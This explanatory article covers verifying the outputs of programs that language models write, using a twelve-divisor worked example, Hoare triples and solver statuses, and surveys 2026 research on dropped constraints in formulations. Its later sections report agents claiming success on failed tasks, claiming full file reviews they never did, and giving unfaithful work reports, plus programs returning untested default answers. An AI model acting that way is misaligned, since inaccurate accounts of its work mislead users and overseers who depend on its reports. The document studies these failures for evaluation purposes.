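# Checking a model's answer against the stated condition

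## What a stated condition demands and what a returned output shows

A language model, the kind of system behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, often answers a problem by writing code that looks for an answer, running it and reporting the output. It is easy to report the output too quickly. A printed number shows only that the program ran to its end and printed it, so the model still needs to check whether the number meets every condition in the problem.

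*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes this problem in ordinary software. A user enters x, gets back y, and usually can't tell whether y is correct or the product of a bug. The problem is worse with a language model, because the same system decides what the program should look for, writes it, and then reports that the job is done. Any of these steps can go wrong without the program crashing.

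### The condition as a relation

One small example is the problem of finding the largest whole number below 100 that has exactly twelve divisors and for which the numbers just below and just above are both prime. A divisor of a number goes into it with no remainder, counting 1 and the number itself, so 12 has six divisors (1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12). A prime has exactly two. The numbers below 100 with twelve divisors are 60, 72, 84, 90 and 96. The answer is 72, which is between the primes 71 and 73.

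Computer scientists usually state such a task as a relation between problems and answers. Tell (2024) gives the standard form in *On defining PPT-search problems and PPT-optimization problems*, a note on problems that fast randomised algorithms can solve. R(x, y) is true when y is a valid solution to the problem x, and the task is to take x and output a y that makes R(x, y) true, if one exists. Here x is the bound, 100, and R(100, 72) is true. In a software task, x might be a bug report and the code it concerns, and y the repaired code.

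The *condition* is everything the problem demands of an answer, taken together. It breaks up into *requirements*, each of which one can test separately. The twelve-divisor problem has five:

- R1: y is a positive whole number below x.
- R2: y has exactly twelve divisors.
- R3: y − 1 is prime.
- R4: y + 1 is prime.
- R5: no number larger than y meets R1 to R4.

All five must hold, so R(x, y) = R1 ∧ R2 ∧ R3 ∧ R4 ∧ R5, where ∧ means "and". An answer is only a *candidate* until somebody shows that it meets the condition. The results for the five numbers with twelve divisors are as follows.

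| Candidate | R1: below 100 | R2: twelve divisors | R3: prime just below | R4: prime just above | R5: no larger solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | yes | yes | yes (59) | yes (61) | no (72 is larger) |
| 72 | yes | yes | yes (71) | yes (73) | yes |
| 84 | yes | yes | yes (83) | no (85 = 5 × 17) | yes |
| 90 | yes | yes | yes (89) | no (91 = 7 × 13) | yes |
| 96 | yes | yes | no (95 = 5 × 19) | yes (97) | yes |

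The last column has a "yes" for 84 because R5 concerns only the numbers above the candidate, and nothing above 84 meets the other four requirements. So 84 meets R5 even though it isn't a solution. Each wrong candidate fails exactly one requirement, which is enough to make it wrong.

### Searching and checking

A solver takes x and looks for a y, while a *checker* takes x and a candidate y and reports whether the stated requirements hold. The two can be separate programs. A problem belongs to the class that Tell studies only if there are fast algorithms both for finding its solutions and for recognising them.

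Checking a solution is usually easier than finding one. Goldreich (2010), in *The P versus NP Question*, asks whether this everyday experience is a coincidence or a fact about the world. In his title, P stands for the search problems that an algorithm can solve efficiently, and NP for those whose solutions an algorithm can check efficiently. Most researchers believe the two differ, though nobody has proved it.

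For 72, a reader can do most of the check by hand in a minute, by listing the twelve divisors and confirming that neither 71 nor 73 is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. Those four primes are enough because any composite number below 81 has a prime factor below 9.

Anyone with a checker can also solve the problem by running the checker on every candidate in turn. This works well for 99 candidates but scales badly. A University of Washington course reading from autumn 2025 gives the example of colouring the n points of a network with three colours, where there can be 3ⁿ colourings to try. With fifty points, that is about 7 × 10²³. A solver for harder problems therefore has to take shortcuts, and it may return a candidate it never checked.

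A checker that omits a requirement can accept a wrong answer. In the twelve-divisor problem, a checker without R5 accepts 60, one without R4 accepts 84 and 90, and one without R3 accepts 96. A checker without R1 accepts 108, which has twelve divisors and lies between the primes 107 and 109.

In R2, 72 is the largest number below 100 that lies directly between two primes, even without the condition on divisors, so a checker that doesn't count divisors would make no mistakes on this problem. If the bound is raised to 105, the same checker accepts 102, which lies between 101 and 103 but has only eight divisors. The right answer is still 72. A checker can therefore be incomplete and still give correct verdicts on the one problem it was tried on.

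### When a returned answer is enough

Sometimes one can trust an output without checking it, because one already knows that the program is correct. In 1969 Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced a notation for exactly this kind of knowledge. In its modern form it reads

{P} C {Q}

where C is a program, P is the *precondition* (what must be true before C runs) and Q is the *postcondition* (what will be true afterwards). The whole expression means that if P holds at the start and C comes to a halt, then Q holds at the end. Hoare himself put the braces around the program and used other letters.

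Let Q be R(x, y). The inference from "the program returned y" to "y meets the condition" then requires {P} C {R(x, y)} to be true and P to be true of the particular x. It also assumes that the computer executes the programming language as the proof supposes, a proviso that Hoare spelled out. In this argument, the returned output shows only that C halted, and the other premises must be established separately.

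Preconditions are easy to overlook, and a program with no bug can return a wrong answer when its precondition fails. Binary search looks for a number in a list by comparing it with the middle entry, discarding the half where the number cannot be, and repeating. Its precondition is that the list is in increasing order. If it searches the list 3, 1, 2 for 3, it compares 3 with the middle entry, 1, discards 1 and everything before it, compares 3 with 2, and wrongly returns "not present". As McConnell and colleagues point out, binary search does not detect that its precondition fails, and detecting this would generally take far longer than the search.

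Proving the triple {P} C {Q} takes work, even for tiny programs. Hoare's example divides a by b through repeated subtraction. It starts with remainder r = a and quotient q = 0, and as long as b is no larger than r, it subtracts b from r and adds 1 to q. Dividing 17 by 5 takes r through 17, 12, 7 and 2 while q goes through 0, 1, 2 and 3. At every stage, a = r + b × q. The proof shows that one pass through the loop preserves this equation, so it holds after any number of passes, and that the loop can stop only when r is smaller than b. The postcondition is that a = r + b × q and r < b.

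Hoare called this postcondition necessary but not sufficient for the program's correctness. One reason is that his rules do not cover halting. If b is 0, the loop subtracts nothing and runs forever, yet the triple is still true because it applies only to runs that end. A postcondition can also be weaker than the condition the user had in mind. For example, a sound proof that a program for the twelve-divisor problem always returns a number meeting R1 to R4 still allows the program to return 60.

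Most programs come with no such proof. Hoare described how programmers instead try a program on particular cases, fix it when the results look wrong, and come to believe that it always works after enough good cases. A language model that writes a script, runs it and gets a plausible number has much the same kind of evidence, often from a single case.

The alternative is to evaluate R(x, y) for the one y that the program returned, without examining the program itself. McConnell and colleagues argue that this is more practical, since it is difficult to show that a whole program is correct and often easy to show that a particular output is. An incorrect program can still return a correct output. For example, a program that always prints 72 is incorrect, but its output is right for x = 100. For x = 70 the right answer is 60, and a checker with all five requirements would reject 72 because it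 is not below 70.

### Requirements about the answer and about the alternatives

How easily one can check an output depends heavily on the kind of requirement. One can test R1 to R4 by looking at x and y because they concern only the answer, whereas R5 concerns every other number that might have been the answer.

A University of Toronto handout similarly distinguishes problems that require any solution meeting the conditions from problems that require the best such solution. Its example of the second kind is the travelling salesperson problem, where the goal is to find the cheapest tour of a set of cities. One can confirm that a given tour costs less than some budget by adding up the costs of its legs and checking that no city is missing, but confirming that it is the cheapest requires knowing something about all the other tours.

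"Best" is one of several words that bring in the alternatives. Write S(z) for "z meets all the requirements that concern the answer alone". Then:

- *y is the largest* means S(y), and no z greater than y has S(z).
- *y is the only one* means S(y), and no z other than y has S(z).
- *L is the complete list* means that S holds for everything in L and for nothing outside it.
- *None exists* means that S(z) is false for every z.

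A single example can refute such a statement, as 72 does for the claim that 60 is the largest. Confirming one requires ruling out every alternative, either one by one or with an argument that covers them all. To confirm 72, one must exclude the 27 numbers from 73 to 99, or only three if one already knows which of them have twelve divisors.

Answers of these kinds can look fully checked when they are not. If the task is to list every number below 100 with twelve divisors, each entry in the list 60, 72, 84, 96 is correct, but the list is wrong because 90 is missing. "None exists" is even harder to check, since there is no candidate to inspect. McConnell and colleagues discuss conventional programs that answer only yes or no when asked whether a network has a certain two-colouring, and they say that such an answer gives the user no real information. Their remedy is a certificate, which is extra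 output that makes the answer easy to confirm.

### Agents, benchmarks and graders that err

Much of the evidence on how often models report wrong answers comes from tests of *agents*, which are language models working in a loop with tools. An agent runs a command or edits a file, reads the result and decides what to do next. A *transcript* is the complete record of one attempt, including the model's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) separates the transcript from the *outcome*, the state of the world when the attempt ends. For example, an agent may write at the end of its transcript that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. The agent's sentence is a *claim*, a statement that the task is done, that the answer is right or that a check took place.

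A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, used to compare systems. The *grader* gives the verdict that counts, and may be a checker, a suite of software tests, another language model or a person. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, the agent receives reports of real faults in popular Python projects and must repair the code. The grader then runs the project's tests, and a repair passes only if the tests that failed before now pass and the others still pass.

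Graders and checkers can accept a wrong candidate (a *false pass*), as when a checker without R4 accepts 84, or reject a right one (a *false rejection*). Anthropic gives an example of false rejection from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical tasks that agents carry out on a computer. An audit showed that a task could require a script without specifying its location, while the tests checked one particular place, so an agent could meet every stated requirement and still fail.

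*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) uses the term "outcome validity" to mean that an evaluation comes out positive if and only if the agent succeeds at the task, which rules out both errors. Not every useful checker aims for such a demanding standard. Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan, whose theory McConnell and colleagues summarise, required a checker to reject a wrong output with high probability, but allowed it to reject a correct output if the program being checked gives a wrong output on some other input.

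Some answers fall outside both definitions because the condition does not settle them. Tell considers the task of estimating a probability, where an estimate is good if its error is at most 1/t, for some chosen t, and bad if its error is 2/t or more. He calls an estimate with an error between those limits "in limbo", and a checker may accept or reject it. Tasks in ordinary language probably have many more such answers than mathematical tasks do.

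Graders err, so when an agent's claim and the grader's verdict disagree, either the agent claimed a success it did not have or the grader rejected good work. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) handles this by regrading the work independently and testing the agent's claim against the second result.

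## How a program can return an answer it never tested

When a language model solves a problem with code, it reads the wording, turns it into constraints, writes code for them, runs the code, reads the output and gives a final answer. The model can lose a requirement at any of these steps, and the later steps then use only the requirements that remain.

| Step | How a requirement can drop out |
|---|---|
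| From wording to constraints | The constraints omit it or contain a weaker version |
| From constraints to code | The code tests a weaker version, searches too small a range or stops at the first hit |
| Running the code | A time limit ends the search and the program returns its best answer so far, or an error handler returns a default |
| From run to output | The program treats a "feasible" solution as "optimal", or rounds a number |
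| From output to final answer | The model copies the wrong value |

### Three faulty programs

The twelve-divisor problem is short enough to show some of these faults in full. The Python programs below share two functions, one that counts the divisors of n and one that tests whether n is prime.

```python
def divisors(n):
    return sum(n % d == 0 for d in range(1, n + 1))

def prime(n):
    return divisors(n) == 2
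```

The first program scans down from 99 and stops at the first number that passes its test.

```python
for y in range(99, 0, -1):
    if divisors(y) == 12 and prime(y + 1):
        print(y)
        break
```

The program prints 96. Scanning down correctly finds the largest number that passes the `if` line, but that line doesn't test y − 1, so the program never checked 95, which is 5 × 19.

The second program also scans down, and it tests both neighbours. To save time, it replaces the function `prime` with a shortcut:

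```python
def prime(n):
    return n % 2 != 0 and n % 3 != 0 and n % 5 != 0
```

This program rejects 96 because 5 divides 95, then tries 90. It wrongly accepts 91 (7 × 13) as prime and prints 90. The shortcut accepts only three composite numbers below 100 (49, 77 and 91), so a few spot checks would probably not reveal the error. If the bound is 90 instead of 100, the same program prints the right answer, 72.

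The third program goes back to the correct `prime` and tests both neighbours, but it scans up:

```python
for y in range(1, 100):
    if divisors(y) == 12 and prime(y - 1) and prime(y + 1):
        print(y)
        break
```

The program prints 60, which passes every test in the code, and the tests are all correct. But none of them checks R5, the requirement that no larger number qualifies, which depended entirely on the direction of the loop.

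All three programs run without error and print a plausible number.

### Requirements that disappear in translation

For harder problems, a model often leaves the search to a *constraint solver*, a program that takes a list of variables and constraints, sometimes with an objective to maximise or minimise, and looks for values that satisfy the constraints. The model's main task is then to write this list, called the *formulation*, so that it matches the problem's wording.

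In *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 to write programs for 100 problems in scheduling, routing, packing and similar areas. Each program had to work on many sets of input data, or *instances*, and there were 4,577 instances in all. The programs that called a solver from Python gave 837 answers that contradicted the reference formulation. Twelve problems produced 750 of these answers. The researchers read the code for those twelve and found that in every case the mistake was in how the problem's wording had been translated into constraints.

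Dropped requirements accounted for 38% of the 750. The descriptions each listed four to ten requirements, some in the middle of a paragraph or in the notes on the input. If a model writes out only seven of nine requirements, the solver applies only those seven, and the verifier then rejects the answer for breaking one of the other two.

Another 16% came from models treating a problem as a more familiar one. In the travelling purchaser problem, a buyer has to collect goods from several cities but may skip cities where there is nothing to buy. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek-V3.2 both required a tour of every city, as in the travelling salesperson problem. A further 10% came from misread special values. In one routing problem, a fuel cost of 0 meant a free move, but GPT-5.3-Codex's code treated it as a missing road and banned all such moves.

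The remaining 36% came from mismatches in the output format, which makes them harder to interpret. In a problem about kidney exchanges, all three models marked an unmatched pair by linking it to itself, which the verifier didn't accept. The descriptions rarely explained such conventions. Some of these answers may therefore have been wrongly rejected, and the true share of dropped requirements may be higher than 38%.

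Translation can also weaken a requirement. *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers* (Raza and Milic-Frayling, 2025) gives an example from a law school admissions test, in which Stacy does not repair any type of machine that Yolanda repairs. The correct constraint is that, for every type of machine, Stacy and Yolanda do not both repair it. A faulty translation writes `Exists` instead of `ForAll` in the code, so the constraint has to hold for at least one type, not all of them. Both of them could then repair televisions, as long as there is another type that they don't both repair.

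Optimisation problems allow more such errors because they also have an objective. Li and Hai (2026) list the common ones in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*. A formulation can omit a constraint, reverse an inequality, apply a limit to the wrong quantity, leave a cost out of the objective, or minimise where it should maximise. It can also hard-code a number it should read from the input, which does no harm until the input changes.

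### Searches that end early

Even with correct constraints, a program must search all the candidates. In Python, `range(1, x)` runs from 1 to x − 1, so writing `range(1, x - 1)` for "below x" skips the last number. With x = 100, this skips only 99 and the answer to the twelve-divisor problem is still 72, but with x = 73 it skips 72, and the largest match is 60.

Models also narrow the range on purpose to save time. In a second round, Wang and colleagues asked for programs that were efficient as well as correct. Some programs then contained limits on the search that the model had never proved. For a problem about planning print runs, GPT-5.3-Codex assumed a cap on how far any single item could exceed its target. On some instances the best solution lay beyond the cap, and the share of instances solved correctly fell from 100% to 43%. On average, though, programs with unproved limits did slightly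 better than the same model's ordinary programs for GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini, and worse for DeepSeek.

A solver returns a *status* along with its solution, and this shows whether the search finished. The names vary a little between solvers.

| Status | What the solver has established about the formulation |
|---|---|
| OPTIMAL | It has a solution and a proof that none is better |
| FEASIBLE or SATISFIABLE | It has a solution but no proof that none is better |
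| INFEASIBLE or UNSAT | It has a proof that no solution exists |
| UNKNOWN | It stopped with neither a solution nor a proof |

If a solver finds 60 and then runs out of time, it returns 60 with the status FEASIBLE. If the program prints the solution without the status, the reader can't tell whether the search finished. *DCP-Bench-Open* (Michailidis, Tsouros and Guns, 2025) gives models a code template in which the line `if model.solve():` decides whether to print a solution or "No solution found". In CPMpy, the Python library that the template uses, `solve()` returns true for any solution, optimal or not. If a model adds a time limit and the solver reaches it, code that follows the template will print the best solution found so far as though it were the answer.

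Even an answer labeled OPTIMAL can be wrong. CP-SAT, the solver in Google's OR-Tools library, also returns OPTIMAL when a formulation has no objective, because any solution is then as good as any other. If the formulation of the twelve-divisor problem omits the objective of maximizing the number, CP-SAT can return 60 and label it OPTIMAL.

*CP-SynC* (Song and Cohen, 2026) uses the solver's status as one stage in a series of checks on generated formulations. A formulation passes this stage if the solver reports either SATISFIABLE or OPTIMAL, so passing does not show that the solution is the best one. The final evaluation checks this separately by adding a constraint to a reference formulation that the objective must be strictly better than the reported value, then running the solver again. If no solution exists, the reported one was optimal. For the answer 60, the solver would search for a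 number above 60 that meets R1 to R4, and would find 72.

Time limits are harder to notice when the model sets them instead of the user. Wang and colleagues found that models often put their own limits into the code, so they had to forbid this in the instructions. Models also kept adding error handlers that passed difficult instances from the solver to a Python search they had written themselves, and the instructions had to forbid that too.

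Some programs return a default answer when they have not found a solution. One problem asks for a way to pack small squares exactly into a larger one. For large instances, GPT-5.3-Codex's program did no search and returned a placement with every small square in the same corner. For a problem about a knight's route on a chessboard, DeepSeek-V3.2's program tried twenty random starts and, if they all failed, listed the board's squares row by row. A comment in the code reads "hope for the best". Both defaults have the right format, so a check of the format alone accepts them.

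Such faults are common when the model writes the search itself. Wang and colleagues estimate that faulty searches caused about 63% of GPT-5.3-Codex's wrong answers in plain Python, about 51% of DeepSeek-V3.2's, and about 29% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. They based the estimate on a comparison of problems the models failed only in plain Python with problems they also failed with a solver. Gemini more often returned nothing when it had no solution.

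### From the output to the final answer

Suppose 50 passengers need seats in vans that hold 20 each. If the formulation doesn't require whole numbers, the solver returns 2.5 vans. Python's `round(2.5)` gives 2, because Python rounds halves to the nearest even number, and two vans seat only 40 people. The solver's output met all of its constraints, but the rounded answer breaks the most important one, that every passenger has a seat.

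Errors can also occur when the answer is copied from the program's output. A program that prints 71, 72 and 73 on one line, to show the primes on either side of 72, makes it easy to report 73 instead of 72. Python numbers the items in a list from 0, so "worker 3" in the output may be the fourth worker in the problem. In Song and Cohen's system, a language model writes a separate function to convert the solver's variables into the required format, and this function can also have bugs.

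For these reasons, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ORSMT*, check the reported result separately from the formulation. They test whether the reported decision is allowed, whether it has the reported value, and whether any allowed decision is better by more than a stated tolerance. Variables that must be whole numbers stay whole numbers throughout the check. All three tests use the formulation in the code, so they find errors in reporting but not in translation.

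### How often the code runs and how often the answer is right

Wang and colleagues counted an answer as returned if the program produced output in the right format within 256 seconds, and as correct if a verifier also accepted it. The models wrote programs in plain Python, in Python with the CP-SAT solver, and in MiniZinc, a language for stating constraint problems, also with CP-SAT. The results below are for the ordinary instructions, which did not ask for efficiency.

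| Model | Type of program | Instances with an answer | Instances with a correct answer | Correct share of returned answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Plain Python | 47.8% | 29.1% | 60.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Python with CP-SAT | 52.3% | 43.9% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | MiniZinc | 33.8% | 30.0% | 88.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Plain Python | 78.1% | 63.4% | 81.2% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Python with CP-SAT | 78.6% | 70.2% | 89.3% |
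| GPT-5.3-Codex | MiniZinc | 56.5% | 52.2% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Plain Python | 70.8% | 60.6% | 85.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Python with CP-SAT | 81.6% | 71.6% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | MiniZinc | 58.8% | 54.4% | 92.5% |

Between 7% and 39% of the returned answers were wrong, depending on the model and the type of program. Solvers helped, probably because a solver's answer at least satisfies the constraints the model wrote. The answers MiniZinc returned were correct most often, but it returned far fewer. The models date from late 2025, and newer ones probably do better.

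Before this evaluation, each model had up to four rounds to repair its program. The feedback covered only whether the program ran, produced output in the right format and finished in time. A program that omitted a constraint could pass all these checks on the first attempt.

*DCP-Bench-Open* tests how well models solve problems by writing programs, including when they fix the errors they can see. It extends an earlier benchmark, CP-Bench, from 101 problems to 164. Michailidis and colleagues also corrected some of the older problems, which had incomplete descriptions or too many constraints in the reference formulation. The best of seven models solved 75% of the problems in one attempt. Extra computation, such as sampling many programs and taking the most common answer, raised the best result to 91%.

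Michailidis and colleagues separate *detectable errors*, such as crashes and timeouts, from *modelling errors*, where the code runs but gives a wrong answer or finds no solution. They then let each model review its program once, using the output or error message. For Kimi K2, the review reduced total errors from 54 to 47 and detectable errors from 37 to 16, but modelling errors rose from 17 to 31. A user who trusted any program that ran would therefore have got more wrong answers after the review than before. For GPT-5.1, the review reduced both kinds of error.

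Other benchmarks also show a gap between programs that run and programs that are right. In *NLData2Opt* (2026), which tests optimisation problems that combine text with data, consistently fewer programs produced the right objective value than compiled. The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) reports the largest gap, from tests of a system called ReLoop. On problems that combine several parts, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote a formulation that the solver could solve in 91.1% of cases, but a correct one in only 0.5%. Wang and colleagues found nothing close to this gap for the same model, so its size depends on the problems.

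### Why a correct solver cannot repair a wrong translation

Let F be the set of numbers that meet R1 to R4, and F′ the set that the formulation allows. In the twelve-divisor problem, F = {60, 72}. If the formulation omits the test of y − 1, as the first program did, F′ = {60, 72, 96}. A correct solver returns the largest member of F′, which is 96. In Hoare's terms, the solver's postcondition concerns F′, and nothing in its input could make it return 72 instead.

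Omitting a constraint can only add members, so the largest member of F′ is at least as large as the largest member of F. If any added member is larger than the true answer, a correct solver will return a wrong answer. A poor solver that stopped early might have returned 72 by luck, so using a better solver doesn't help and can make the result worse.

An unwanted extra constraint can instead exclude valid answers. If the formulation also requires y to be below 70, then F′ = {60}, and the solver returns a number that meets R1 to R4 but isn't the largest. If the extra constraint rules out everything, the solver reports that no solution exists. This error is easier to notice, although a model may still give "no solution" as the answer.

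Error messages help only with faults that cause errors. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SemOPT*, tested this on IndustryOR, a benchmark of industrial optimisation problems. They call an error *syntactic* if the code fails to run or the solver finds no solution, and *semantic* if the code returns a value for the wrong problem. Semantic errors were more common. After three rounds of reflecting on its own work, the model had corrected 66.7% of the syntactic errors but only 21.4% of the semantic ones. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* similarly puts pure coding errors, the only ones a solver's error messages can help to fix, at 21–31% of failures.

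Zhang and colleagues came close to testing the argument directly. They collected 18,204 outputs from six sizes of Qwen2.5, an older family of open models, on 3,034 problems. Each output was meant to contain a mathematical formulation and code for it. About 67% had code from which the researchers could extract a working formulation, but only 27.1% had the right answer. The researchers then repaired the outputs, partly by generating the code from the mathematics, and used a solver to prove that the two matched. The share with a proven match rose from 43.2% to 88.2%, but the share with the right answer rose only to 40.2%. More than half of the outputs with matching code and mathematics were still wrong, most likely because the mathematics described a different problem from the text. Some of these models are very small, so the error rates don't carry over to leading models, but whatever model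 translates the problem, a match between code and mathematics doesn't show that the mathematics fits the text. A model's own reasoning can also share the misreading. *VeriSimpl* (2026) describes cases in which the model's reasoning and the solver agreed on an answer to the same wrong problem.

A wrong formulation can also produce the right number. *ConstraintBench* (2026) points out that most optimisation benchmarks run the code and compare a single objective value with the expected one. Li and Hai note that a formulation with the wrong constraints can match this value by accident, and that a correct one can fail to match it because the expected value is wrong. Running the same program on other data catches some of these accidental matches. When Michailidis and colleagues required programs to solve every hidden instance of a problem as well as the one in the prompt, accuracy was significantly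 lower.

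## How often models report success they have not achieved, and why

After the program has run, the model writes a final message, and many users read little else. A model with a wrong or unfinished answer can still report this honestly, for example by writing that the search timed out or that it never tested one of the requirements. In 2026, several research groups measured how often models report success instead. The rates they found range from 3% to 96%, largely because the groups counted different things and divided by different totals.

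### Three things to compare a claim with

One can check a model's claim against the outcome of the task, the transcript of what the model did, or what the evidence in the transcript supports. A *false success* is a claim of success on a task that the grader marks as failed. An *overclaim* is a claim that the transcript contradicts, whether or not the task succeeded. An *unfaithful report* contains at least one overclaim or at least one claim about the work that the transcript does not support.

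The twelve-divisor problem, whose answer is 72, shows how the three come apart.

| What the model did and reported | False success | Overclaim | Unfaithful report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanned upwards, stopped at 60, reported 60 as the largest | yes | no | yes |
| Tested only 60 and 72, reported 72 and a test of all 99 numbers | no | yes | yes |
| Tested only 60 and 72, reported 72 as the largest | no | no | yes |
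| Tested all 99 numbers with a library function that has an unknown bug and accepts 91 as prime, reported 90 | yes | no | no |

In the third row, the answer is right and the model did not make up any work, but its two tests do not rule out a larger number that qualifies. In the last row, the model had good evidence for an answer that is wrong.

### Success claimed on failed tasks

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied false success in tau2-bench, a customer service benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a database. The grader checks whether the database ends in the state the task required. In a typical false success, the agent tells the customer that a refund of $686 has gone to their card, but the database holds no such refund.

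Advani collected 9,876 runs by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Of these, 1,730 failed. He labeled each failed run by the wording of the agent's last message: a false success if it contained phrases such as "successfully" or "all set", an honest failure if it contained phrases such as "I cannot", and ambiguous if it contained both or neither. On a sample of 200, human readers agreed with the labels 91.5% of the time.

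| Domain | All runs | Failed runs | False success (share of failed runs) | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

Across the three domains there were 616 false successes, which is 35.6% of the failed runs but only 6.2% of all runs. A user who has just read a claim of success needs to know what share of such claims are false. If all 8,146 successful runs also ended with a claim of success, that share is 616 out of 8,762, or 7%. It would be much higher for a weaker agent that misreported its failures at the same rate, because that agent would fail more often.

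The telecom figure is based on 15 cases. In that domain the simulated customer can also check the current state, whereas in the other two only the agent can change it. If the agent says the phone now works, the customer may soon reply that it doesn't. Advani suggests that this kind of independent check reduces false reports of success, but he treats this as a hypothesis because tau2-bench has only one such domain, which also differs from the others in other ways.

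The share of failures that were false successes also varied widely between models. It was 13% for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before it answers.

In a second benchmark, AppWorld, agents operate simulated apps for email, payments, music and so on, then write "success" or "fail" into a database, so no one has to interpret their wording. Advani found 1,879 failed runs with such an entry, and the entry was "success" in 1,425 of them (75.8%). The models are old (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder), so the figure is weak evidence about current ones. It also isn't a share of all failures, because Advani left out 3,120 runs that stopped without writing an entry and two agent designs that wrote "success" whenever they finished, regardless of the outcome.

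### Claims that the transcript contradicts

The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Nolan (*Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, 2026) about a user who gave Anthropic's Claude Code 80 files to go through one by one. The agent said all 80 were done and supplied a full report, but it had opened only 11 of them.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a benchmark of five file-review tasks of this kind, such as auditing the security of a billing service or vetting a collection of mathematical proofs. All the files fit into each model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The researchers ran twelve models 20 times on each task, asking them in the prompts to say how they scoped their reviews. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the tasks, which left 1,140 runs.

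The researchers counted a file as opened if even one line found only in that file had reached the agent or one of its helpers. Even by this generous standard, the agents left at least one file unopened in 774 runs, or 67.9%. Another language model then compared the final message and any saved report with the list of unopened files. The researchers had also planted defects in the files, and they recorded how many each review missed.

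| Coverage, and the report on it | Runs | Share of all 1,140 runs | Share of the 774 incomplete runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every file opened | 366 | 32.1% | – | 342 of 1,055 (32.4%) |
| Incomplete, and the report admits it | 152 | 13.3% | 19.6% | 367 of 478 (76.8%) |
| Incomplete, and the report leaves it out | 213 | 18.7% | 27.5% | 273 of 650 (42.0%) |
| Incomplete, and the report claims a full review | 409 | 35.9% | 52.8% | 720 of 1,237 (58.2%) |

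Smyth and colleagues call the last two rows *misleading*, and these make up 622 of the 774 incomplete runs, or 80.4%. Only the last row consists of overclaims in the strict sense, which matters when comparing models. For example, Grok-4.6 falsely claimed a full review in 8 of its 82 incomplete runs, but did not mention the gap in another 54. The misleading share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

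Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects more often than agents that opened every file (58.2% against 32.4%). They missed more because they left text unread, not because they made a false claim. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the evidence for it and 1.8% of the time when they had not. Agents that said their review was incomplete missed the most defects, but their users knew about the gap.

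These rates come from tasks chosen to be demanding. Smyth and colleagues say that smaller collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they warn against applying the rates to agent work in general. But the standard for counting a file as opened misses some shallow reviews. Among the runs that opened every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines.

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) found a lower rate in *AgentSWE*, where they asked coding agents to build other agents from a written requirement. They compared the builders' final reports with the builders' own records. The records contradicted 9 of the 61 reports (15%), made up of 6 of 42 on agents built from scratch and 3 of 19 on attempts to improve an existing agent.

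Yet most of the builders' work was poor. The 50 agents built from scratch averaged 11.2 out of 100 on hidden test cases. Eleven of them finished with at least 90 on the two sample cases the builder could see, but averaged 9.9 on the hidden ones. A builder that reported its high sample score would have been telling the truth, since nothing in its record showed how the agent did on other cases. A low rate of overclaims therefore doesn't mean that most of the work succeeded.

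The agents that the builders delivered also made false claims. In a third group of tasks, which involved adding features to an existing product, 13 of the 33 delivered agents reported outcomes that their own logs or state contradicted. One declared its run complete after leaving four of its five required kinds of output empty on every hidden case.

### Claims that go further than the evidence

Benchmark designers choose the tasks, so the rates of false success reports on benchmarks may not match those in ordinary use. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled real conversations between developers and coding agents in public software projects. They checked 435 work reports against records of the preceding work. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%) and three or more in 57.

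The 37.24% is a share of all reports, whether or not the work succeeded, so it is not comparable with Advani's 35.6%, which is a share of failed runs. A single wrong count makes a report unfaithful, even if the report is long and otherwise accurate. Yang and colleagues say that the figure describes their sample and is not an estimate for the whole collection. The developers had chosen to log their sessions publicly, and some claims remained undecided for lack of records.

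To find out what kinds of claim go wrong, the researchers used a separate set of 339 claims that the agent had admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them.

| Kind of claim | Claims (share of 339) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 (69.3%) | The agent pushed its changes to the wrong repository and reported "Done" |
| Misreported observation | 45 (13.3%) | The agent added four to-do files to six and reported a total of 14 |
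| Faulty technical explanation | 42 (12.4%) | The agent named one audio component as the cause of silence without isolating it |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | The agent called a new release healthy on the strength of a check on the old one |

Some claims belong to more than one kind, so the counts add up to more than 339. The set leaves out errors that no user noticed, and those may be different.

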